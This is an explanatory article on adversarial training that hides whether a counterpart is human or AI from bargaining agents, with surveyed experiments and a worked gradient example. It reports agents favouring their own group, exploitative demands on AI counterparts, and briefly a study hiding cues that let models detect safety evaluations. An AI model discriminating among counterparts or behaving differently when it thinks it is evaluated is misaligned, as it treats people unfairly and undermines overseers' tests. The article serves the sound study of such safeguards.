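# Adversarial removal of counterpart-type information from agent representations

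## What counterpart-type information is and what removing it means

Adversarial removal of counterpart-type information is a proposed safeguard for AI agents that bargain or cooperate with others. Such an agent may deal with both people and other AI systems, and may come to treat them differently. During training, a second network predicts from the agent's internal numbers whether the counterpart (the party the agent is dealing with) is a human or an AI, and the training process adjusts the agent until those predictions fail. The technique is about a decade old and comes from research on moving classifiers between kinds of data and from research on fairness, where the aim was to hide a person's race or gender from a classifier. No published experiment appears to have applied it to human-or-AI labels, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from demographic attributes in text. The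 analogy is worth testing because both kinds of attribute can show in how a party writes even when they are unstated.

### A bargain over ten units

For example, an agent might have to split 10 units with a counterpart. Each side names a demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each side gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Before choosing its demand, the agent reads the counterpart's messages and its offers from earlier rounds.

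An even split is stable in this game because, when both sides demand 5, neither gains by changing its demand alone. A split of 7 and 3 is also stable, because the best reply to a counterpart who is sure to demand 7 is to demand 3. The rules don't determine which split occurs, so it depends on convention, which can be based on any difference the parties can observe. One such convention is to demand 5 from humans and 7 from AIs, which benefits an agent that follows it as long as AI counterparts settle for 3.

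People bargain differently with opponents they are told are AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people split 12 points in groups of three. Each opponent was labelled Human or AI on screen, though all of them were people. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Language-model agents also respond to the distinction. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents stopped favouring their own group when the prompt described the other group as human.

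To follow the convention, the agent must tell the types apart. Suppose it guesses the counterpart's type correctly with probability *a*, for humans and AIs alike. Its average demand is then 7*a* + 5(1 − *a*) on AIs and 5*a* + 7(1 − *a*) on humans, a gap of 4*a* − 2. With perfect accuracy, it demands 2 units more from AIs. At 60% accuracy the gap shrinks to 0.4 units, and at 50% it is zero. An agent that cannot tell the types apart cannot discriminate between them, even if it would gain by doing so, but it can still demand 7 units from everyone.

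Below, "type" means whether the counterpart is a human or an AI. An agent could make finer distinctions, for instance between a copy of itself and a different company's model, and a representation could hide the human-AI distinction while still exposing a finer one.

### The parts of the agent and the test

This kind of neural-network agent chooses its demand in two steps. An encoder turns the messages and the record of offers into a representation, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A policy then picks the demand from those numbers alone, so it cannot use any information the encoder leaves out.

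Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, motivate the same split with a data owner who sells representations to outside companies. Some buyers care only about accurate predictions, and others might want to discriminate. The owner controls neither group, so the protection has to be built into the representation. A policy that maximises its share of 10 units resembles the buyer who cares only about accuracy. The counterpart's type is not part of its objective, but it will exploit type if that increases its share.

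The adversary is a classifier that engineers train to predict the counterpart's type from the representation, while they train the encoder to make those predictions fail. Madras and colleagues point out that if the adversary is weak, the owner will underestimate how much a determined buyer could discriminate. Engineers therefore need a separate test after training. They freeze the encoder, run it over conversations in which they know who was human, and train a new classifier, called the fresh probe, on the resulting representations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, define success by this test. An attribute has leaked if a classifier trained this way can predict it better than chance, and it is guarded if nobody can train such a classifier. Showing that an attribute is guarded would require ruling out every possible classifier,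 but an experiment can try only a few.

Chance level is the score of a guesser who knows only how common each type is. With equally many humans and AIs, it is 50%. If four in five counterparts are human, it is 80%, because a probe can reach that score by always answering "human". Scores also vary more by luck on small test sets. On 200 balanced conversations, pure guessing scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests, while on 10,000 it usually stays within a point of 50%. Leakage is the fresh probe's accuracy above chance, so 56% on a large balanced test is a leakage of 6 points. A score well below chance also reveals the type, because the probe's answers can be reversed.

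### Why deleting the label is not enough

A much simpler safeguard is to drop the field that marks the counterpart as "human" or "AI" before the input reaches the encoder. That would have been enough for the players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, because the counterparts were people under both labels. It fails against real AI counterparts because other inputs correlate with the missing one and so predict it, as Elazar and Goldberg explain for race and gender.

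Writing style alone carries a great deal of information about whether a text came from a person or a language model. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and from GPT models to the same short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. They paired each human answer with a machine one and fitted a simple statistical classifier to surface features of the two texts. It separated human from machine answers with 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were conspicuously long. Length mattered much less for GPT-5, and punctuation and typing errors were more informative.

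A bargaining agent has a harder task, since it faces one counterpart and has no matched pair to compare. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on 557 pairs of chat transcripts. In each pair, one party was a human in one transcript and an AI in the other. GPTZero identified the human with 89.4% accuracy when it compared the two transcripts, and with 77.4% accuracy when it classified transcripts one at a time. Even the lower figure may overstate how well it would do in ordinary negotiations, because the human questioners in these chats were trying to expose the AI.

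Vocabulary is part of style, and studies have found that it differs between people and models. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), rare words were the clearest sign of machine text. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that model-written dialogue contains more words such as "think" and "because", and more talk of achievement and power, than human dialogue. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares negotiation messages from the board game Diplomacy and finds that people tease, apologise and build trust in ways that models largely do not.

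Whoever writes the AI's prompt partly controls these cues. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people mistook a GPT-5 partner for a human 12% of the time under its default prompt and 59% of the time when the prompt asked for brief descriptions full of analogies. They identified human partners as human 84% of the time.

Response time remains available as a cue when the wording changes, though there is less evidence for it. People need longer to type longer messages. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a manual check of participants who had answered faster than about 260 characters a minute. Some of their answers read like AI text, but many were just short replies from quick people. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI agents in a web browser pause while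 the model works and then act in a burst. Yet the minimal set of cues left after its tests included no measure of pauses, only the rate of mouse events and the spread of click durations, neither of which an agent bargaining by text message would observe.

Offers can also reveal a counterpart's type. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the same chip-trading game with people and with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People mostly proposed to give about as many chips as they asked for. The models were more generous, in the extreme case offering five chips for one. The researchers warn that people who recognise such a conceding AI may rationally bargain harder, which would be an early form of the ten-unit convention.

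Humans and LLMs play differently even when they exchange no words. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors and found that frontier models beat simple scripted opponents more often than people did and tracked those opponents' habits in more elaborate ways. But a difference on average may not be enough to tell whether a particular player is a human or a model. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most of the models it tested accept lower offers than people do, but also that GPT's choices passed as human in every game.

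An engineer could strip out typing errors and hold back replies for a fixed time. But the record of offers has to stay, because the agent cannot bargain without it.

### Present, readable, used

People who say an agent "knows" its counterpart is an AI may mean any of three things. Type is *present* in the representation if the vectors are distributed differently for human and AI counterparts, whether or not anyone has found the difference. It is *readable* by a given probe if that probe, with its particular design and training data, predicts type better than chance. The policy *uses* type if altering only the type information in the representation would change the policy's demand.

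A judge can fail to use information that is present. Zhao and colleagues gave the answer pairs to human and AI judges and scored them on a sensitivity scale where zero is guesswork. On the same set of GPT-5 texts, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer but only 0.27 when asked to find the human's, while GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on both tasks. When GPT-4 judged texts from its own model generation and was asked to find the human answer, it scored −1.11, far below guesswork, because it relied on length, the most informative feature available, and took the longer answer to be the human one.

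The same lesson holds for trained classifiers. On Hager and colleagues' transcripts, a classifier that used word frequencies scored 47%, no better than chance, while a small language model trained on the same data scored 78.5%. Anyone who had tested with word frequencies alone would have concluded that the transcripts didn't reveal counterpart type. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports that people working in text-based teams labelled AI teammates human more often than AI (358 judgments against 217). That result is evidence about what people can detect, but it doesn't show what a network could extract from the same messages.

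Information can also be readable from a model's internal states but have little or no effect on what the model does. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on the internal states of three language models as they played games against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or roles. In four of five cases, the probes recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the models did when asked directly. But the models' moves followed these internal estimates poorly. When the experimenters pushed the internal states towards a particular belief, the chosen action shifted only weakly, and the best move given the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. None of the hidden facts was whether the opponent was human, so the result applies to counterpart type only by analogy. Still, it suggests that asking an agent whether it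 thinks its counterpart is an AI is a poor way to check what its representation contains.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested two gender cues in prompts: the name at the end, and whether the wording was typical of men or of women. In a small Llama model, probes could easily detect the wording style through most of the network, and style changed the model's answers. The gender of the name was much harder to detect, and the name had no effect on the answers. Because the name was hard to detect, this is not the cleanest example of a cue that is readable but unused. Still, deleting the names would not have removed the cue that affected the answers.

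*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) states how the last two claims are related: "Decodability is necessary for a causal role, but not sufficient for one." The first half is true if "decodable" means decodable by some classifier, but not if it means decodable by one particular probe, and certainly not by the commonly used linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A policy with several layers can use a pattern that no weighted sum picks up, so a failed linear probe does not show that the policy ignores type. A more direct test of use is to rewrite the counterpart's messages in another style, keep the offers the same, and see whether the demand changes.

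Adversarial removal aims to eliminate counterpart-type information from the representation. If the representation has the same distribution for human and AI counterparts, a condition called full invariance, then no probe can predict counterpart type better than chance, and a policy that acts on the representation alone must make the same distribution of demands on both. This holds for any such policy, so it still applies if the agent's owner later retrains the policy on top of the same encoder.

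Full invariance can also make the agent worse at bargaining. Suppose AI counterparts accept offers of 3 units more often than people do. To bargain well, the agent needs to keep track of who has accepted low offers, but that record also predicts type, so full invariance forces the encoder to blur it. Conditional invariance requires only that the representation have the same distribution for both types among cases with the same task-relevant label, such as counterparts with the same lowest acceptable share. An agent that meets this condition may still demand more from AIs on average, because more of them would accept a low offer, but it cannot single out the AIs among counterparts whose lowest acceptable share is 3.

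## Behavioural experiments: whether agents detect and act on a counterpart's type

Hiding a counterpart's type from an agent is useful only if the agent would otherwise act on it. An agent can learn the type from a statement, such as a label in its prompt, or infer it from the counterpart's messages and moves. Experimenters have mostly studied these routes separately. Some state the type and see whether the agent behaves differently, while others withhold it and ask the agent to guess. None of the experiments below tests both whether an agent infers the type and whether it then acts on that inference.

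### When the prompt states the type

Wang and colleagues found that their agents stopped favouring their own group when the other group was human. They borrowed their method from social psychology. In experiments Henri Tajfel published in 1970, people received a meaningless group label, then divided rewards between two other people, and they tended to favour whoever shared their label.

Wang and colleagues' version used 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent played a student at a boarding school. In one condition, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the other, all 64 formed a single group and their instructions described a second group as entirely human, although no people took part.

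On each trial, an agent picked one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix with two rows. The column fixed how many points each of two other students received, and the agent itself received nothing. Column 7, in the middle, treated both students alike. When one student came from the agent's own group and one from the other group, lower columns favoured the agent's group. The matrices came in three families, which differed in what favouritism cost the other student:

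- In the equal-penalty matrix, the other student lost one point for each point the favoured student gained. Column 1 paid 18 and 6, against 12 each in the middle.
- In the double-penalty matrix, the other student lost about twice what the favoured one gained. Column 1 paid 12 and −21, against zero each in the middle.
- In the half-penalty matrix, the loss was about half the gain. Column 1 paid 19 and −14, against −2 each in the middle.

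The table gives the average column the agents chose when the two students came from different groups. For comparison, the agents also divided points between two students from their own group and between two from the other group. Those choices averaged between 6.5 and 7.4 in every condition.

| Matrix | All agents | Other group described as human | "Human" group, after tampering with the agents' beliefs (mildest / strongest) |
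|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.53 / 6.02 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.72 | 6.38 / 2.88 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.16 / 2.22 |

When everyone was an agent, the agents chose lower columns than in the comparison trials, by about 2.1 columns in the double-penalty matrix, 2.7 in the equal-penalty matrix and 3.6 to 3.9 in the half-penalty matrix (all *p* ≤ 0.01). In the equal-penalty matrix, an agent that picks column 4 instead of column 7 gives 15 points to its own group's member and 9 to the other student. When the other group was human, the gaps were at most 0.2 columns and none was significant.

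The half-penalty result probably overstates the favouritism. The total number of points awarded is higher at both ends of that matrix than in the middle (5 against −4), so an agent that only wanted to maximise the total would choose one end or the other. A slight preference for its own group would be enough to make it choose column 1. The double-penalty matrix is better evidence because favouritism there lowers the total, and the agents still favoured their own group.

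The agents wrote notes to themselves after each trial. In the all-agent condition, their favouritism towards their own group grew steadily during the experiment. In the human condition, choices in the different kinds of trial became more alike over time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that favouritism is the default and that a learned norm about humans suppresses it, but only while the agent believes its counterpart is human. They tested this by tampering with what the agents had stored about their counterparts, so that the agents doubted the "humans" were real. Favouritism returned in all three matrices, weakly in the mildest version and very strongly in the strongest. It disappeared when they added a check that kept unverified identity claims out of the agents' stored notes.

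The weaker of these effects are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Wang and colleagues give *p*-values without naming the test or reporting standardised effect sizes. In the mildest version, the double-penalty average was 0.44 columns below the own-group comparison, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.22. An ordinary unpaired test on those figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.13, rather than the reported 0.01 or less, although a test that paired each agent's choices might give a lower one. The experiment also planted the agents' doubt that their counterparts were human. It shows that an agent's belief about its counterpart can change how it treats them, and that outsiders can manipulate the belief. It doesn't show that agents come to doubt people's humanity in ordinary use, and it covers only one small model.

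A study of many more models found much weaker effects. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name something from each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a number. A model won one game if its answer matched the other player's, and another game if the answers differed. The prompt described the other player as another language model, an identical copy or "another person".

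The reasoning that the models wrote before answering reflected the prompt's description of the other player. The researchers had a separate model classify what each text implied about that player. Many texts didn't mention the other player's identity, but among those that did, the most common belief matched the prompt (a human in the "person" version and a copy in the "copy" version). The reasoning about how to answer also changed with the description. Models that had to differ from a copy of themselves wrote more about choosing at random, and models that had to match one wrote more about answers that stand out as the obvious meeting point.

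The models' choices changed little with the description of their counterpart. Compared with "another language model", the words "another person" raised the rate at which two runs of the same model gave the same answer by 0.9 percentage points in the matching game and 1.2 points in the differing game. "Copy" raised the rate by 1.7 points in the matching game and lowered it by 2.0 points in the differing game. None of these average changes was statistically significant, but models that don't reason step by step did significantly better in the differing game when told they faced a copy.

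This does not prove that the models ignored the other player's type, because a model's choices can change without changing how often two runs agree. If the model switched from "Paris" to "London" in every run when told that the other player was a person, the runs would agree exactly as often as before. Neither player in these games can gain at the other's expense, so the games also leave no room for the kind of exploitation that is possible in the ten-unit bargain.

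Models can use a counterpart's stated identity when it helps with the task. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote explanations to help another solve 100 mathematics problems. The prompt named the solver in some runs and called it only "another agent" in others. Naming the solver raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the helper gave them more structured explanations. Strong solvers gained almost nothing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well either way. In a second experiment, models wrote answers for a judge and could tailor them to its preferences when they knew which model was judging. All of these counterparts were AIs, so the results concern distinctions between models, which are finer than the distinction between humans and AIs.

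### When the agent has to work it out

Choi and colleagues also tested whether models could identify one another without being given a name. They collected answers from nine models in five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to mathematics, coding and summarisation tasks, open-ended questions, and questions about politics and morals. Other models then read a single answer and chose its author's family from a list.

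Many models were over 90% accurate on answers from their own family, but a model that always named its own family would score 100% on this measure. The F1 score is more informative because it also falls when a model attributes other families' answers to its own. It runs from 0 to 1, and the GPT models scored 0.37 for recognising GPT's mathematics answers. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if each model contributed equally many answers, a judge that always replied "GPT" would score about 0.36. On mathematics at least, the high accuracy may therefore reflect the models' tendency to name their own family more than an ability to recognise its answers.

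Models were worse at recognising other families. Accuracy was 33.8% when the author model came out before the judge's training data ended and 14.9% when it came out later. If the five families were the only options, guessing would have scored 20%. Models built for step-by-step reasoning scored 2 to 6.5 F1 points higher on other families. Llama's answers stood out by their style, and Claude's more by the preferences they expressed. An agent that recognises one kind of AI may therefore miss another, particularly one released after its own training.

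A bargaining agent would also have more than a single answer to go on. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) let the judge ask questions. The judge was a model, and its unknown partner was equally likely to be another instance of the same model or a different model instructed to imitate it. After the conversation, the judge had to decide which of the two it had talked to, so guessing would score 50%.

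In 2,160 such conversations among nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged correctly 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 55% to 58%, and the two Mistral models and Qwen3 32B scored 51% or lower. Imitation was a separate skill from detection. GPT-5.4 was a poor judge but fooled the other models 91% of the time when imitating.

Longer conversations helped the good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude's success rate rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. When Claude imitated Gemini, Gemini's success rate rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% after three to five turns. Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, made no progress against Gemini however many turns it had. An agent that seems unable to identify its counterpart after one message may be able to by the fourth, so testing only opening messages could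 miss most of the leakage.

The judges usually asked about identity, style or formatting, and often also about mathematics, logic or facts. When the researchers forbade questions about identity and style, most of the outcomes they retested stayed about the same, although Claude Opus's results changed in some pairings. Removing surface style from the messages may therefore not defeat a judge that can ask hard questions.

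The imitators in these conversations were trying to hide, whereas an AI negotiator may make no such effort, which would make it easier to spot. But the judges were instructed to investigate and had no other task, so the results don't show whether a model would probe its counterpart's identity while negotiating over something else. All the partners were also AIs. The closest evidence about people comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 judged paired human and machine texts well, though it was also instructed to judge.

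### Offers as a cue

A bargaining agent can get evidence of its counterpart's type from the offers it sees, without asking questions. In Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, people proposed roughly even trades, while language models offered more than they asked for in return. The researchers recruited 216 people to play in groups of three, then gave the models the same starting positions so that only the players differed. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players could gain by trading away the chips they valued least.

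People and the better model could be told apart by how they traded, but not by their final results. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gain and GPT-4o about 62%. People mostly proposed trades that would earn them something. The models often proposed trades that earned them little or even lost them money, and other models usually accepted.

Qian and colleagues also built a third kind of player, a program that estimated what the others' chips were worth to them and proposed the trade with the highest expected profit. It asked for more chips than it offered, and the others often refused, but it reached 74% to 80% of the possible gain across the versions of the game. People were less generous than the language models but more generous than the program. An agent that had learned to read generosity as a sign of AI would therefore judge the program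 to be the least AI-like of the three.

The link between offers and type may therefore be less stable than the averages suggest. It depends on which AIs are in the market, and newer language models may trade differently. Each player made only three proposals per game, and Qian and colleagues did not test whether a few proposals are enough to classify a player. They also never mixed people and AIs in one group. The claim that offers reveal type is an inference from averages, although a reasonable one for agents that meet the same counterpart many times.

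### How a visible cue becomes a habit

The experiments described so far used agents that were already trained. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) observed discrimination develop during reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Their cue was colour, so the experiment applies to human and AI counterparts only by analogy. Of the experiments covered here, it is still the closest to the process that would produce the convention of demanding 7 from AIs.

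Six players had to pair up and row boats across a river to reach apples. A pair that paddled together moved quickly. A player who "flailed" made slow progress and made a paddling partner lose points. Each player was purple or teal and wore a small badge, reassigned in every episode, that let others recognise it from one race to the next. Colour was at best a hint of whether a player would paddle, which was what mattered in a partner.

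Each learner trained among 20 fixed players, half of them paddlers and half of them purple. The researchers varied how closely colour matched conduct, from no association to a perfect one. They then tested the learner among new players whose colour had nothing to do with their rowing, and scored how far it sorted its partners by colour more than by conduct. Choosing at random gives a score between −10 and 10, choosing purely by colour gives 28 to 48, and choosing purely by conduct gives −48 to −28. The researchers compared learners with and without a recurrent network, a component that lets an agent remember earlier races. The average scores were:

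| Learner | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only the learners with memory relied less on colour by the end of an episode than at the start. Those that trained on eight races also discriminated less than those that trained on two, presumably because they had more chances to find out who paddled. But none of the designs learned to ignore colour reliably.

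The composition of the training population mattered just as much. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the association between colour and conduct. Learners from populations without an association scored slightly below zero in the last race, and those from the most biased populations always scored above zero, sometimes close to the score for choosing by colour alone. The researchers had expected scores to jump instead as soon as there was any association, because an agent that purely maximised reward should exploit any association it can detect. They suggest that the learners were hedging, since each episode drew only five partners from the population and colour could be misleading in any one episode.

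The learners could see how other players behaved, which was a better guide than colour. In Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' mathematical model of the game, suppose that two cooperators earn 3 each, a cooperator with an uncooperative partner earns 0, and half the players of the favoured colour cooperate. Over eight rounds, an agent that sticks with one colour and never drops a bad partner earns 12 on average. An agent that drops bad partners but stays within the colour earns about 21. An agent that watches how everyone behaves and picks cooperators from the second round on earns 22.5, out of a possible 24. The trained learners behaved most like the agent that earns 12.

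A bargaining agent could go wrong in the same way. If the AIs in its training settle for 3 units more often than people do, it may learn to demand 7 from anything that writes like an AI, even if nobody tells it to discriminate. It may keep doing so after the AIs it meets have started to hold out for 5. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues deliberately did not study remedies, so it is unknown whether hiding colour would have made the boat-race learners pay attention to rowing. Writing style is also a much subtler cue than a coloured square, and modern language models are very different from these small networks.

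### What behaviour cannot locate

All of these experiments measure only an agent's inputs and outputs. They can show that a label changes an action, provided everything else stays fixed, but they cannot show where the network stores the information or, in many cases, whether the agent has worked out the counterpart's type.

Equal treatment can depend on agents knowing a counterpart's type. In Wang and colleagues' human condition, the agents chose almost the same column whether or not a human was involved, so an auditor who saw only those trials would have found nothing wrong. But the word "human" accounted for the difference from the all-agent condition, so the agents must have been using it. In this case, their knowledge that a counterpart was human seems to have protected the humans.

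An agent can treat counterparts differently without identifying their type. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, players described abstract figures to a partner who had to pick them out. When a description had worked, GPT-5 tended to reuse its wording the next time that figure came up if its partner was another GPT-5, but success had no significant effect with a human partner. Nobody had told the model what kind of partner it had. It may have detected its partner's type, or it may have been responding to different messages, since 68% of descriptions in human pairs were analogies such as "the ice skater", against 5% in GPT-5 pairs. When given new instructions to use short analogies, GPT-5 did build on successful descriptions with human partners, so the difference was not a fixed reaction to people.

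The same ambiguity would arise in the ten-unit game. An agent that raises its demand after every generous offer would demand more from Qian and colleagues' language models than from people, even if it had no notion of "AI". Its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent that classifies its counterpart and then applies a rule for AIs. Hiding type would do little harm to the classifying agent, but the agent that relies on generosity would bargain worse under full invariance because it would lose information about past offers, which also predicts type.

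Even a clear behavioural effect doesn't show which of the network's internal vectors an adversary should read, or whether information about type is concentrated in a few components or spread over many. An agent might combine message length, punctuation and past offers, each a weak clue on its own, and an adversary that checked for only one of them would miss the combination. Engineers have to train classifiers on the internal vectors to find where the type information is and how it is distributed.

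## How an encoder is trained against an adversary that predicts type

Adversarial training takes a classifier that reads the agent's internal vectors and uses its predictions to change the encoder.

### Where the method comes from

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of picture to work on another. In one experiment, they had labels for digits on plain backgrounds but none for digits blended into photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57% of the blended ones correctly. They added a second classifier that predicted which kind of picture the network had received, and trained the encoder to make this classifier fail. Accuracy on the blended digits rose to 81%, compared with 99% for a network trained on labelled blended digits. They measured success by accuracy on the new pictures,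 so the representation had to mix the two kinds only enough to improve that accuracy.

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained the adversary to predict a personal attribute instead of the kind of picture. They predicted income from census records while hiding gender, and hospital readmission from medical records while hiding race. Hiding the attribute was their goal. Madras and colleagues (2018) tied the adversary's objective to particular definitions of fairness.

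*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the method to hide cues a language model could use to detect whether it is undergoing a safety evaluation. Its setting is the closest of the four to an AI agent, but the cues in its experiments were things like a user's stated persona, and none indicated whether a counterpart was human.

### The objective

Let *x* be everything the agent has received from its counterpart so far, and let *t* be the counterpart's type, +1 for an AI and −1 for a human. The encoder, with adjustable weights θ, turns *x* into the representation *h*. The policy, with weights ω, chooses a demand from *h*. The adversary, with weights ψ, also takes *h* as input and outputs a probability that the counterpart is an AI.

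Two losses measure how badly these networks do. The task loss, L_task, is high when the agent bargains badly. The type loss, L_type, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the adversary gave to the true type. It is close to 0 when the adversary is confident and right, 0.69 when it gives both types 50%, and higher still when it is confidently wrong. Training then pursues two goals at once:

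Adversary: choose ψ to minimise L_type(θ, ψ)

Encoder and policy: choose θ and ω to minimise L_task(θ, ω) − λ L_type(θ, ψ)

The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much hiding type matters relative to bargaining well. Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns to raise the adversary's loss while the adversary learns to lower it. This is a minimax problem.

The encoder also needs a task loss because, as Edwards and Storkey point out, an encoder trained only to defeat the adversary could output the same vector for every input. An agent's representations would then contain no information about counterpart type, but the agent would make the same demand of every counterpart, whatever they had offered.

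### One round of training

In Santos-Grueiro's version, a round runs in this order:

1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into representations. The engineers know the hidden attribute for each one.
2. The adversary predicts the attribute, and a gradient step lowers its loss. The encoder stays fixed during this step.
3. The updated adversary predicts again. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight affects a loss, carries the gradient of the adversary's loss back to the encoder with its sign flipped and multiplied by λ.
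4. The encoder's weights move according to this reversed gradient plus the ordinary gradient of the task loss. The weights that serve only the task follow the task loss alone.

Standard software updates every weight to reduce the same loss, but here the encoder has to increase the loss that the adversary reduces. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the two networks. The layer passes *h* through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary still receives the normal gradient and gets better at predicting type, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make type harder to predict. Without the layer, the encoder would learn to make the two types easier to tell apart.

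An engineer can get the same result by subtracting λ L_type explicitly in the encoder's update, as Santos-Grueiro's pseudocode does. Using both this subtraction and the reversal layer would cancel the reversal. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a later account of the method, the layer multiplies by −1 and λ weights the type loss itself, so a low λ also shrinks the adversary's own gradient and makes it learn slowly.

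Ganin and Lempitsky update all the networks in a single pass, while Edwards and Storkey alternate, using one batch to train the adversary and the next to train the other networks. Edwards and Storkey observe that the adversary and encoder have to stay roughly matched, because an overly strong adversary gives the encoder weak gradients and a very weak one gives it uninformative gradients. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

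A common precaution is to let the encoder learn the task first. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.76 a fifth of the way through training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, ran a warm-up phase before introducing the adversary.

### A step by hand

A network with a single number as its representation is enough to show what the reversed gradient does. Let

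*h* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*t*

where *s* is a feature that matters for the bargain and *t* is the counterpart's type. A real encoder never receives *t* directly, so here *t* stands for a perfectly reliable cue in the counterpart's style. Set *s* = 0 and *w*₂ = 0.5, and assume that the task loss doesn't depend on *w*₂. The adversary's probability for "AI" is σ(*vh*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *v* = 1.

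For an AI, *h* is 0.5 and the adversary gives "AI" a probability of 0.622. For a human, *h* is −0.5 and "human" gets the same 0.622. The type loss is therefore −log 0.622 = 0.474 in both cases. Its gradient with respect to *w*₂ is

−*v*(1 − σ(*vw*₂)) = −(1 − 0.622) = −0.378

With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary descent would raise *w*₂ to 0.538 and make type more visible. Reversing the gradient, with λ = 1, lowers it:

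*w*₂ = 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.378 ≈ 0.462

If the adversary takes its step first, *v* rises to 1.019 and the answer still rounds to 0.462. With *v* = 20, the adversary predicts every counterpart's type with near certainty and the encoder's step shrinks to about 0.0001, which is the problem that Edwards and Storkey describe.

After the step, the adversary gives the true type a probability of 0.614 instead of 0.622. It still classifies every example correctly, because *h* is still positive for AIs and negative for humans. In this example, the type is hidden only when *w*₂ = 0. In a real representation, variation in other features can mask a small difference between the types, so shrinking the difference reduces leakage. But a newly trained probe can learn larger weights and recover any type information that the variation doesn't mask.

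### The sign flip

At *w*₂ = 0 the type loss still has a slope of −0.5, so the reversed gradient keeps pushing *w*₂ down. The slope is negative because an adversary with *v* = 1 associates positive values of *h* with AIs, and its loss would rise if AIs had negative values. If *v* stayed at 1, the twelfth step would carry *w*₂ past zero.

At *w*₂ = −0.1, an AI produces *h* = −0.1 and the adversary gives "AI" a probability of only 0.475. It therefore classifies every AI as human and every human as an AI, for an accuracy of 0%. Its loss is 0.744, higher than the 0.693 it would have if type were hidden, so this result is better than hiding type under the encoder's objective. But the representation still reveals type completely, because refitting the adversary with any negative *v* makes it right every time. Santos-Grueiro lists this "signal inversion" among the degenerate solutions that such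 training allows.

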